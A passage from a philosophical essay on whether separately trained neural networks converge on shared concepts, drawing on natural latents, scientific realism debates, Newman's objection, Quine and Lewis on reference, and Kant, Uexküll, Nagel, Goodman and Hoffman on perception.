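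There may also be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observation, and the observations are independent once we know that quantity. Suppose X₁ is an animal's hair length and X₂ is its leg length, and both are Gaussian and imperfectly correlated. Body size might mediate between them, but we can't calculate an animal's exact size from its hair length alone. The only quantities we could calculate from either measurement are constants, and a constant can't explain the correlation. So there is no exact natural latent, and Alice has no guarantee that Bob's explanation will translate into hers.

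Larger groups of observations can help. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate, so the bias is approximately a natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500. Body size may similarly be an approximate natural latent if each observation consists of many measurements.

The division into observations is harder to justify. Suppose two particles are always in the same half of a box, and each is equally likely to be anywhere in that half. The position of either particle reveals which half they are in, so the half is redundant, and it is also a mediator. If we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the gap between them, the midpoint still reveals the half, but the gap doesn't, because gaps are distributed the same way in both halves. The half is then no longer redundant, and there is no exact natural latent, even though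 the particles have not changed.

Wentworth replies that physics favours some divisions. Because influences are local, he argues, it makes sense to treat each small region of space and time as an observation, rather than use variables that mix the states of several distant regions. How we describe a single region doesn't matter, since changing its coordinates without losing information leaves its relation to other regions the same. Excluding variables that mix regions rules out many strange descriptions, but it may rule out too much. Physicists often describe a group of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which mixes the positions of all the particles.

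Even when everyone agrees on the division, a natural latent, like Gaussian hair and leg lengths, has no preferred coordinates. A metal gear has a rotation speed and a temperature, and we can estimate both from any moderately large piece of it. If Alice records these and Bob records their product and ratio, each can work out the other's figures. So if Alice's pair is a natural latent, Bob's is too, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

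Looking at other parts of the world may separate temperature from rotation speed. If the gear and its housing have the same temperature but only the gear turns, temperature alone can be a natural latent between them. The choice of parts therefore matters even more, because it also affects which quantities count as separate concepts.

### The temperature of a gas

Wentworth and Lorell's most physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two regions some distance apart. The temperature of such a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so we can estimate it from the molecules in either region. With N molecules, the typical error, as a fraction of the temperature, is

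√(2/(3N))

A cubic millimetre of air contains roughly 10¹⁶ molecules, so the error in estimating temperature from it is about one part in 100 million. Temperature is therefore almost perfectly redundant. It is also approximately a mediator, because collisions scramble the details until the exact state of one region gives almost no information about a distant one beyond their common temperature. Anyone who predicts the two regions as well as we do, and can explain what they have in common, must have a latent variable that determines the temperature, even if they have no word for it.

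Critics of the hypothesis reply that temperature and similar quantities appear only after a physicist has made choices that the gas itself does not determine. Ludwig Boltzmann related a gas's entropy to the number of molecular arrangements that look the same on a large scale. But positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possibilities into cells and count the cells, which is one form of coarse-graining. Whether entropy increases also depends on coarse-graining. Entropy calculated from the exact probabilities of all the arrangements never changes, and it grows only in a coarse-grained description.

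Some of this freedom is harmless. Halving the width of every cell adds the same amount to the entropy of every state of the gas, so the differences in entropy between states stay the same. The choice of which arrangements to treat as equivalent matters more. Suppose a wall separates two isotopes of argon at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes it. An observer who can't tell the isotopes apart would detect no change, but an observer with a membrane that lets only one of them through could have used the mixing to drive a piston.

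Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, treats coarse-graining as a measure of how much control an agent has over a system. On this view, the agent's abilities constrain the coarse-graining, so it is neither an arbitrary convention nor a property of the system alone.

Wentworth takes a similar position in a conversation that Soto (2024) published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction because people care about large-scale patterns, and that it would be useless to someone who cared about the position of one particle. Wentworth answered that even this person would need pressure, volume and temperature, because no measurement is infinitely precise and small errors in a gas soon become large ones.

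A rough calculation supports him. Each collision in air multiplies an error in a molecule's direction by about 100. After ten collisions, an error of one part in 10²⁰ would be as large as the direction itself, and a molecule in air has billions of collisions per second. Almost at once, detailed measurements of the molecules become useless for predicting where the particle will be, and only the large-scale quantities still help. An observer can ignore some of those quantities, but can't usefully track much more. Wentworth did accept Soto's conclusion that observers with different sensors might have different abstractions.

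Natural latents also avoid part of the coarse-graining objection, because their definition doesn't involve counting cells. The information that two regions share stays the same however finely we describe each region, as long as the descriptions lose no information. But the choice of regions brings back the problem of scale. If each observation is a single molecule, N is 1 and the formula gives an error of about 82 per cent, so temperature is not redundant. If one end of the container is hotter than the other, two regions may have different temperatures, so no single temperature is redundant. Temperature is a natural latent for large enough regions of a gas near equilibrium. That may be enough for an observer who can measure only such regions, but most of the world is not a gas near equilibrium.

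### Do descriptions at different scales fit together?

If good abstractions depend on scale, a learner that studies the world at every scale needs some way to relate its abstractions at one scale to those at another. The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that one theory reduces to a more fundamental one if its laws follow from the fundamental theory's laws together with statements that link the two vocabularies, such as "temperature is mean kinetic energy". Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents can provide such links. If an old theory made correct predictions about two parts of the world, and a new theory fully explains how those parts are related, the new theory's latent variables must determine any natural latents the old one used.

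Actual reductions often don't fit Nagel's account exactly. Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but according to Newton's theory the acceleration is about 0.03 per cent lower a kilometre above the ground. Newton's laws therefore imply an approximation to Galileo's law but, strictly speaking, contradict the law itself. Temperature also can't simply be mean kinetic energy, because radiation has a temperature even in a box with no molecules.

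Some theories do not blend smoothly into each other. Wave optics should turn into ray optics as the wavelength of light shrinks towards zero, but the two disagree where rays bunch together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. There, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, while wave optics predicts a finite brightness with fine fringes. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining such patterns requires ideas from both theories. There is a similar break between general relativity and Newtonian gravity. Relativity has a single structure that determines both distances and durations, while Newtonian physics needs two, and stating precisely how relativity reduces to Newton's theory in the limit requires reformulating Newton's theory. If physics is a patchwork of such theories, a learner with data from every scale might end up with a patchwork of concepts instead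 of a single ontology.

This is a more serious problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts one shared model of reality, than for natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to particular parts of the world and doesn't require a concept to have the same microscopic basis everywhere. If a box contains both gas and radiation at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature from either. Temperature is then approximately a natural latent between them, even though one consists of molecules and the other of light. A Newtonian and a relativist who make the same predictions about two parts of the solar system must also share any natural latents between those parts. But the theorem gives no reason to expect natural latents at different scales to combine into a single description.

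### From shared information to shared concepts

So far, sharing a concept has meant only that one learner's latent variable determines another's. This is weaker than it sounds, because one quantity can determine another even if nobody could calculate the second from the first in practice. If Bob encrypts everything he knows about the plants, his latent variable still determines the species, so the theorem applies, but Alice may never find the species in it without the key. For interpretability researchers, the form in which a network stores information can matter as much as the information. Wentworth has accepted this criticism and said he was working on how abstractions are represented.

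The theorem also doesn't show that learners will represent natural latents separately. Wentworth points out in AXRP that a system could behave optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, so that everything in between looks like noise. He expects training to favour more orderly systems, because they keep working when the data or their own parameters change slightly. He and Lorell give two further reasons to expect learners to represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so storing it would help a system with limited capacity that has to predict one part of the world from another. It is also the largest redundant quantity, so tracking it would help a system that can't rely on any single input. These arguments are plausible, but they aren't theorems about learning. There have also been few experiments. Wentworth has tried some simple tests on networks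 that recognise handwritten digits, and says his priority has been to find the right definitions.

There may also be too many natural abstractions. Temperature stands out because almost nothing short of simulating every molecule would improve on the predictions it allows. Trees and windows don't stand out in this way, since we can usually predict a tree's behaviour a little better by also considering its species, its age or the state of its roots. A definition of natural abstraction loose enough to include windows may also include a vast number of other things, and which of them a mind uses could depend on its architecture, training and goals.

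In his conversation with Soto, Wentworth replied that a generally intelligent mind can learn new abstractions when it needs them. He compared this to a game whose players only find out late what counts as winning. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information useful for many possible goals, so they have reason to learn many abstractions and stay able to learn more. He argued that if an AI system came to care about some obscure pattern of molecules, people could understand the pattern once they paid attention to it.

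That may be too optimistic, because a concept can depend on many others that a person would have to learn first. A reaction mechanism is hard to grasp without understanding bonds, charges and electrons, and an AI system's concepts might require much more prior learning. Wentworth's reply also changes what the hypothesis predicts, since two minds might be able to learn all the same concepts and still use different ones at any given time. Researchers who examine a trained network see only the concepts it currently uses.

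## If networks agree, does that show that they describe the world?

Even if the disputes over measurement are resolved in favor of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and separately trained networks do represent the same inputs in the same way, it would take a further argument to show that they represent the world as it is. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* separates five easily confused claims: representations learned from different languages and kinds of data share a structure, the amount they share is growing, the shared structure is accurate, its accuracy is growing, and it represents the fundamental structure of reality. The first claim doesn't imply any of the others. Networks could all share an inaccurate structure, and they could become more accurate without becoming more alike.

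### The case for trusting agreement

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar inference for decades. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. Hilary Putnam, Richard Boyd and others defended a strong form of this view in the 1970s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, the strong form holds, among other things, that there is a determinate world that doesn't depend on minds or languages, and that true theories are true partly because their concepts correspond to real properties.

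Putnam's main argument for realism was that it is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If nothing like electrons existed, it would be an astonishing coincidence that calculations about electrons keep giving the right answers. William Newton-Smith extended the argument to theories that scientists later reject. Newer theories predict better than older ones, and he thought this would be mystifying unless they also captured more of the truth, even if every theory so far has been false.

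The same reasoning applies to networks, since a network that had learned nothing about animals could hardly classify new photographs of them correctly. Agreement between networks also needs explaining. If ten witnesses who have never met describe the same car, the best explanation is usually that they all saw it. Huh and colleagues also found that language models whose representations more closely resemble a vision model's do better on tests of common sense and mathematics. We should expect this if a better model of the world improves both the resemblance and the test scores.

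The argument assumes that success is a sign of truth and that the witnesses are independent. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### Successful theories of things that don't exist

*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) argues from the history of science that a theory's success is not a reliable sign of its truth. In the early nineteenth century, physicists explained reflection, refraction and polarisation by waves in the optical aether, a substance that supposedly filled all space. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory implied that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experiments confirmed it. James Clerk Maxwell thought there was better evidence for the aether than for any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Physicists now believe that the aether doesn't exist. Laudan listed a dozen successful theories about things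 now thought not to exist, including the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the caloric theory of heat, and estimated that such theories outnumber successful theories of real things by six to one.

A true theory can also be unsuccessful. Alfred Wegener was right that continents move, but his theory was unsuccessful for about thirty years. Most eighteenth-century chemists abandoned the idea of atoms because the atomic theory of the time explained so little.

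The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* argues that the ratio of six to one has no clear basis, because nobody has settled how to count theories. It adds that an induction from past failures ignores the much stronger evidence for current theories. Few people would say that the crystalline spheres of medieval astronomy were as well supported as modern astrophysics. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos added that evidence supports only the parts of a theory that produced its successes, and that those parts tend to survive when scientists abandon the rest. Kyle Stanford objected that realists use today's theories to judge both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so the two judgments are almost certain to match. Psillos replied that we can find out which assumptions a prediction relied on without knowing what later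 replaced them.

Interpretability researchers can make the mistake Stanford describes. If they use human concepts to decide which of a network's features are meaningful, and then attribute the network's success to those features, the network will seem to succeed because it has found the human categories. Ablation is a partial safeguard because it can show that a prediction depends on a feature nobody recognises.

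Henri Poincaré suggested in 1900 that the relations a theory describes can survive when the theory is replaced. For example, Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects reappear in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which interprets them very differently. Poincaré concluded that science can discover the relations between things but not their nature, a position close to what philosophers now call structural realism. This position suits networks well, because measures of alignment compare relations between inputs. A realist could therefore give up the claim that networks find the right features and say only that they find the right relations.

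### Witnesses who read the same newspaper

Networks might also agree because they have similar data and learning biases, just as ten witnesses might agree because they all read the same newspaper report. Vision models mostly learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models from text that people chose to write. Both kinds of data are mainly about things of roughly human size that matter to people, and many of the largest collections come from the internet. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, and common training objectives push their representations into similar shapes. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. On this explanation, networks converge on the regularities in human-made data, and networks trained on very different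 data might converge on something else.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that networks share a structure and draws on the philosopher Anders Søgaard to explain it. Søgaard pointed out that people describing a hike use the words "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they come across those things together. Photographs of hikes also show them together, so networks trained on text and networks trained on pictures learn similar relations. In this account, the world shapes what the networks learn, but only as people experience and record it.

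The paper gives several reasons to reject the Platonic interpretation. Representations learned from English, from Portuguese and from pictures all place dragons near serpents and monsters, even though dragons do not exist. Words such as "hot" may describe our reactions more than the world. Moral terms such as "good" may refer to nothing, and many philosophers who think they do refer to something doubt that it is fundamental.

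These examples refute the claim that everything in the shared structure stands for something fundamental, but not a more modest version of the hypothesis. Landau and Keren (2026) note in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the hypothesis can be read as claiming only that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Stories about dragons help to generate the text on the internet, so an accurate model of that text has to include them. But this version leaves open what the underlying reality is like.

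Researchers can separate the influence of the world from that of shared data by keeping the architecture the same and changing the data. Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching experiment did this by joining a network trained on pictures of objects to one trained on pictures of places. Its success shows that the networks' similarity does not depend on training them on the same collection of pictures. However, people took both sets of photographs, and the networks were most compatible in their early layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges that occur in almost any photograph. Huh and colleagues also describe work by Moschella and colleagues, who connected the first part of a network trained on English to the last part of one trained on French, without training a layer to connect them. But English and French speakers write about much the same things, so these data also differ less than they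 might.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reviews some evidence that does not depend on the internet. Cichy and colleagues compared the brain activity of people looking at 92 pictures with recordings from macaques that had seen the same pictures, and found that the two species' responses grouped the pictures in similar ways. Shared text can't explain this, but shared ancestry might, as might the fact that people chose the pictures. Ritesh Kumar and colleagues found that people tend to describe the smells of chemically similar molecules in similar terms, such as "citrus" or "woody". Chemical properties don't depend on human perception, so this match is harder to attribute to human-made data. But the match was only moderate. A program that predicted the descriptions from the chemistry scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

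A sharper test would change how people collect the data without changing the world it describes. In the earlier example, every network learned a feature for blurred backgrounds because wildlife photographers use long lenses. If someone photographed the same animals with short lenses, a network trained on the new pictures should not learn that feature but should still learn about fur. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* proposes a similar test with a virtual world whose underlying factors are known. Researchers would generate pictures, sounds and text from it, add noise to one of them or leave out part of the data, and see which shared structure remained.

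### Dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses

Even a structure that passed every such test would describe the world only if it represented something in it. On the simplest theory, an internal state represents whatever causes it, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor showed in 1987 that this theory can't account for error. Suppose that pictures of dogs activate some state in a network, but so do pictures of horses in poor light. We want to say that the state misrepresents these horses as dogs, but on this theory it correctly represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It is also unclear whether the state represents the dog, the light it reflects or the resulting pattern of pixels, since all of these are among its causes.

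Agreement between networks doesn't show what their states represent. If two networks respond in the same way to the same dogs and the same badly lit horses, they align perfectly whether their states represent dogs or a wider category that includes both. Landau and Keren conclude that alignment scores can't determine content. They suggest that Gröger and colleagues' findings about chance similarity show the practical consequences of this disjunction problem, but chance similarity and the disjunction problem seem to be separate difficulties. Calibration removes accidental similarity, but even if none of the similarity were accidental, we still wouldn't know whether the states represented dogs or the wider category.

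Ruth Millikan's answer, known as teleosemantics, is that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that this function depends on the state's history. A frog will snap at a fly or a small pellet moving past it. Because flies, not pellets, fed the frog's ancestors, the state that triggers the snap represents flies, or perhaps food, and misrepresents the pellet.

Donald Davidson's story of Swampman challenges this theory. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a human being. The copy behaves just like the original but has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's theory its internal states represent nothing. Neural networks have no evolutionary history either. In Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, learning can also create functions, so Swampman's states, which have no settled content at first, acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings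 and feedback stabilises successful behaviour.

Shea's version extends easily to an image classifier. Training penalises the network for labelling a horse "dog", so a state that helps it produce the label "dog" has the function of picking out dogs. A badly lit horse that activates the state causes an error. To establish that a state has this function, researchers need to know how later parts of the network use it, as well as which inputs activate it. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying the mechanism and comparing representations by what they do in particular tasks, not in the abstract.

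This answer narrows down the possibilities but doesn't always leave just one. If every furry animal in the training photographs also has outer ears, training rewards a state equally for tracking fur or outer ears. A language model's training rewards it for predicting words, so a state could have the function of tracking dogs or merely uses of the word "dog". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* has the same difficulty. It suggests that representations get their meaning from patterns of co-occurrence that have the right kind of causal history, but text about mountains has many causes, including mountains, hikers' memories and the conventions of travel writing.

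### Four people and four objects

Other theories of content are structural. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* explains, they hold that internal states represent part of the world because relations among the states correspond to relations among the things represented. This approach looks promising for networks, since relations are what different networks seem to share. But the mathematician Max Newman found a serious problem with a similar idea almost a century ago.

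Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all. Two systems have the same structure if we can match their members one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their counterparts in the other are. Suppose Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Carla, Carla knows Dev, and Dev knows Ann, but Ann and Carla are strangers, and so are Bob and Dev. Four dots drawn in a circle, each joined to its two neighbours, have the same structure as these four people.

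Any four objects can be given the same structure as the four people, because in logic any set of pairs counts as a relation. For a teapot, a shoe, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower, we can define a relation that holds between the teapot and the shoe, the shoe and the Moon, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower, and the Eiffel Tower and the teapot, but between no other pair. Four objects form six pairs, and each pair can be related or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible relations of this kind. Three of them form a ring, whatever the objects are. So if we know only that some relation arranges the members of a group in a ring of four, all we know about the group is that it has four members. According to *Is Structure Not Enough*, Newman's argument implies that, on Russell's view, we can learn from experience only how many things there are.

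Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, replies that the argument leaves out observation. A scientific theory has to fit what we observe, and most structures won't, so the theory as a whole isn't trivial. But William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman had argued in 1985 that such a theory's claims about *unobserved* things still amount to little more than how many there are.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell's claim. On the first, we know only that there are some relations with a certain structure, so we know only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of particular relations, so we know a great deal, even if we can't identify the objects that stand in them.

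Newman's objection doesn't make agreement between networks trivial, because researchers compare networks on the same pictures and can't choose the pairing afterwards to make the structures match. If each network arranged four pictures in one of the three possible rings at random, the rings would match only a third of the time. The objection does apply to the further claim that the world has the same structure. Some relation among the animals in the pictures is certain to have that structure, so the claim is informative only if we specify the relation, such as common descent or living in the same places.

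Huh and colleagues do specify a relation, how often events occur together, so their claim is substantial. But they allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, even one with no further physical meaning. Their claim is therefore about the statistics of observations, not about what kinds of things produce them.

### Reinterpreting the words

We need words to specify a relation, and Quine argued that we can reinterpret those words too. He used proxy functions, which replace each object with another. Suppose four animals live in a ring of cages, in the order Rex, Tom, Fido, Felix. Rex and Fido are dogs, and Tom and Felix are cats. If each animal's proxy is the next one round the ring, then "Rex" refers to Tom, "Tom" to Fido, "Fido" to Felix and "Felix" to Rex. "Dog" then applies to the proxies of the dogs, Tom and Felix.

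| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Proxy interpretation | True on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rex is a dog" | Rex is one of Rex and Fido | Tom is one of Tom and Felix | Yes |
| "Tom is a dog" | Tom is one of Rex and Fido | Fido is one of Tom and Felix | No, false on both |

If we reinterpret one word and then all the others in the same way, true sentences stay true and false sentences stay false. People would accept and reject the same sentences in the same circumstances, so their behaviour can't show which interpretation is correct. Quine concluded that there is no absolute fact about what words refer to, only facts relative to a chosen way of translating them. If a network's vectors stand for animals, we can likewise change which animal each vector stands for, provided we also change which relations the distances between vectors stand for.

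Putnam, who had by then turned against the realism he once defended, took this further in his model-theoretic argument. He denied that an ideal theory could be false. Such a theory is consistent, elegant and in agreement with every observation anyone could make. Because it is consistent, it has a model, which is a collection of objects that the theory describes correctly. If the model has as many objects as the world, we can pair them off and interpret the theory's words as referring to the partners in the world. If we do this carefully, the theory still agrees with every observation and is also true of the world.

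An obvious reply is that "dog" refers to dogs because dogs cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" too. If he was right, it makes no sense to ask whether ideal networks that passed every possible test could still have missed the world's real categories.

### Are some properties more natural than others?

David Lewis replied in 1984 that Putnam had misunderstood the causal theory. On that theory, causation connects words to things, and reinterpreting the word "cause" doesn't change what causes what. Lewis also thought that something besides causation must rule out perverse interpretations, and he proposed that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Being negatively charged, for example, is more natural than being either negatively charged or owned by a Belgian, because any two things with the first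 property resemble each other in a way that two things with the second need not. Other things being equal, a better interpretation assigns words more natural properties, so "dog" applies to dogs and not to the animals in the next cage. This answers Newman too. Four objects always stand in *some* relation that forms a ring, but finding a natural relation that does so would be a real discovery.

Lewis's proposal also bears on Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, which *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* uses against the Platonic interpretation. The paper calls something "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. Whether grue is a complicated combination of other concepts depends on which concepts we start with. If we start with grue and "bleen", which swaps the two colours in the definition,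 we have to define green as grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before then. No photograph taken so far could show whether a network's emerald feature stands for green or grue. Lewis can say that it stands for green because green is more natural.

This solution assumes that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone's interests are, and that reference depends on this ranking. Lewis defended the assumption mainly by arguing that it helps explain such things as laws of nature and similarity. But it already contains much of the Platonic interpretation's conclusion, so someone who wants to show from the agreement of networks that the world has privileged divisions can't start with it. A realist could instead offer natural properties as a hypothesis to explain the agreement. Shared data and biases would also explain much of it, so the hypothesis gains support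 mainly where networks agree despite having different data and designs.

Even if Lewis was right, agreement between networks about dogs and cities would reveal little about fundamental reality. He thought the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms would have to be. Being a dog is far from perfectly natural by this measure, because its definition would be extremely long.

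*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends explanatory pluralism to researchers looking for the one true way to divide up a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without insisting that only one of these levels is real, and they choose a level according to what they want to explain. If the world that networks describe is like this too, networks with different categories could all describe it accurately, and agreement between networks might show only that their tasks require the same level of description.

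## Does the perceiver determine how the world is divided up?

If several sets of categories can describe the world accurately, a perceiver's senses, body and interests may settle which set it uses. These make up its perceptual frame. Philosophers and biologists agree that frames differ but draw very different conclusions from this. Three theses are easy to confuse:

- Selection: the world has a structure of its own, and different perceivers pick up different parts of it.
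- Imposition: there is a world independent of perceivers, but they add categories that don't match any divisions in it.
- Dependence: the world has no structure apart from the categories that perceivers apply to it.

### Two lights that look the same

Colour is a useful test case. The spectrum of a beam of light is how much of each wavelength it contains. The human eye measures colour with three types of cone cell. Each type adds up the light, giving some wavelengths more weight than others, so the eye reduces the spectrum to three numbers. The table gives rounded, made-up responses for the cones most sensitive to long (L) and medium (M) wavelengths. It omits the third type, which barely responds to these lights.

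| One unit of light | L response | M response |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0 |

Half a unit of green and two units of red produce an L response of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and an M response of 0.5. One unit of yellow produces the same responses, so the mixture looks identical to yellow light, although it contains no light of that wavelength. Physically different lights that look the same are called metamers. Phone screens use them to show a yellow lemon with red and green light. A spectrum measured at 31 wavelengths can vary in 31 independent ways, but the eye registers only three, so human colour vision is not an injective observation of light.

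Metamers fit the selection thesis well. The two lights differ whether or not anyone can see it, and a prism reveals the difference. But metamers also give some support to imposition, because the pure light and the mixture have little in common except their effect on human eyes. An animal with different cones would group lights differently. A defender of selection can reply that producing certain cone responses is an objective property of a light, even if only creatures with such cones have reason to care about it. Dependence is a much stronger thesis, because it would require that wavelengths themselves exist because of our categories. Metamers give no reason to believe this, and we need wavelengths to explain them.

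### Kant on space and time

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that space and time are forms of intuition, his term for immediate awareness of objects, which in humans comes through the senses. In his view, we receive whatever we perceive arranged in space and time, but they don't belong to things as they are in themselves. He warned readers not to use colour to illustrate this view, because he thought colours, unlike space and time, were changes in the person who sees them and could vary from one person to another.

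Kant argued that we can't learn about space from experience, because we must already represent things in space to perceive them as outside us and beside one another. He also argued from geometry that we know with complete certainty, without measuring anything, that two straight lines can't enclose a space. From experience we could learn only that nobody had found an exception so far. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)*, he held that such knowledge is possible only if space and time are forms in which objects appear to us, a view called transcendental idealism.

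Kant noted that people call the rainbow in a sunny shower a mere appearance and the rain the real thing. He accepted this as ordinary physics, but held that the raindrops, their round shape and even the space they fall through are appearances too. By the same reasoning, the wavelengths in a beam of light would be appearances as much as its colour.

Kant argued that we impose forms such as space on what we perceive, but he believed that things in themselves exist independently of us. He denied only that we can know what they are like. He didn't think that space was an illusion, since everything humans can perceive outside themselves is in it. He was sure that all humans share these forms, and said we can't judge whether other thinking beings do. His argument therefore doesn't support the idea that different people or cultures perceive different worlds.

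Later mathematics and physics undermined the argument from geometry. Nineteenth-century mathematicians developed consistent geometries in which two of the straightest possible lines can meet twice, and general relativity uses a geometry of this kind. Light from a distant quasar can pass on both sides of a galaxy and reach the same telescope, so two such paths can enclose a region. We have to find out by observation which geometry describes physical space.

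This does not refute Kant's other argument, because we may still need some representation of space before we can perceive anything as outside us. But the philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg objected that space could be both a form of our intuition and a feature of things in themselves. In the same way, a camera makes every picture rectangular, but some of the things it photographs are rectangular too.

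### The tick and the bat

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll wanted to apply Kant's philosophy to animals. In his 1934 book, translated as *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he asked readers to imagine a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow, containing everything it perceives. He called the world in which an animal perceives and acts its *Umwelt*, the German word for "environment".

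His main example is the female tick, which is blind and deaf. Its light-sensitive skin guides it to the tip of a twig, where it waits until it smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. Then it drops. If it lands on hair, the contact makes it run about until it finds a warm, bare patch of skin, where it burrows in and drinks. A mammal affects its surroundings in hundreds of ways, but only the smell, the contact and the warmth matter to the tick. Experimenters found that a tick that has pierced an artificial membrane will drink any liquid of the right temperature. For the tick, blood and other liquids at that temperature are rather like metamers.

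Uexküll described the relation between these worlds in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He wrote that an animal's environment is only a piece cut out of its surroundings, and that these surroundings are simply our own human environment. On this account, humans see the whole from which other animals select. But he also called it an illusion that all living things inhabit one world with one space and one time. He cited an experiment by Ernst Heinrich Weber to show that even a single person's sense of space varies. If the two points of a drawing compass touch someone's neck a little over a centimetre apart, the person feels them in two places. If the points then move down the back at the same distance apart, they seem to merge into one. Uexküll concluded that perceivers contribute places to the world, and he ended his book by describing a nature that no perceiver can ever know.

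The experiments Uexküll cited support only the claim that a perceiver selects from what is already there. We know that the back is less sensitive than the neck because the compass points stay the same distance apart on both. Similarly, to discover that the tick responds to so few signals, an experimenter has to describe the others that it ignores. The tick, the mammal and the experimenter have to share a space for the experiment to work. If Uexküll replied that this is only the human experimenter's space, the experiment couldn't show that the tick has a different one.

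Thomas Nagel (1974) argued in *What is it like to be a bat?* that some facts are tied to a point of view. Most bats sense the world by sonar, which they use to perceive the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects. We can study how sonar works, but if we imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight, we learn only what it would be like for *us* to behave like bats. To conceive of the bat's own experience, we would need a point of view similar enough to the bat's. Humans may be unable to form the concepts needed to understand some facts about that experience.

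Although bats and people perceive differently, Nagel argued that different species can refer to a common reality, and that they can do so only because their viewpoints are not part of it. He imagined a Martian scientist without vision who could never grasp how lightning looks to us but could understand it as a physical phenomenon. Similarly, the Martian could learn which lights people confuse without knowing what yellow looks like. Nagel thought descriptions become more objective as they depend less on the senses of a particular species, but he left open whether a completely objective description could ever be reached. His argument supports selection for everything except experience itself.

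### Can conflicting descriptions all be true?

Nelson Goodman came much closer to saying that the perceiver determines how the world is divided up. His *Notes on the Well-Made World* (1984) pointed out that the earth stands still on one correct description and revolves around the sun on another. These truths conflict because nothing moves while it is at rest.

Goodman thought that conflicting descriptions, such as "the earth is at rest" and "the earth moves", can be true of different worlds, which we make by making the descriptions. He didn't think that every description is right. The obvious reply is that the earth is at rest relative to itself and moving relative to the sun. Goodman objected that if this means the earth moves *if the sun is at rest*, we have to ask what the sun is at rest relative to, and so on without end. We could say instead that the real facts are the changing distances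 between the earth and the sun, on which both descriptions agree. But Goodman thought that once we attribute some of the world's apparent features to our descriptions, we can do the same with the rest, until no world is left.

Goodman was right that distance might turn out to depend on the description too. According to special relativity, a metre rod that passes an observer at 60 per cent of the speed of light measures 80 centimetres. But physicists found another quantity, the spacetime interval, which combines distance and time, is the same for all observers, and explains why their measurements of distance differ. Goodman could reply that the interval belongs to one more description, but this doesn't show that physicists created it by describing it. His example therefore fits selection at least as well as dependence.

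Goodman's earlier puzzle about "grue", which fits every green emerald seen before 2050 as well as "green" does, is a better argument that the perceiver imposes categories on the world. His solution was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it to make predictions, and "grue" is not. On this view, human practice makes "green" the better category for predicting what we will see next.

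The world still constrains the choice of categories. Someone who believes that all emeralds are grue expects the emeralds first observed in 2051 to be blue. If they turn out to be green, the prediction is wrong regardless of the vocabulary used to state it. Versions of grue with later dates would remain, so observation can rule out some categories but can never narrow them to one. David Lewis's natural properties, if they exist, would determine which categories are right.

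### Perception as a desktop

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has used natural selection to argue for a conclusion much like Kant's. His interface theory, which he set out with Singh and Prakash in *The interface theory of perception*, compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular, but the file inside the computer is neither. *Objects of consciousness* applies this to seeing a lion, arguing that something in the objective world causes the experience but almost certainly doesn't resemble a lion.

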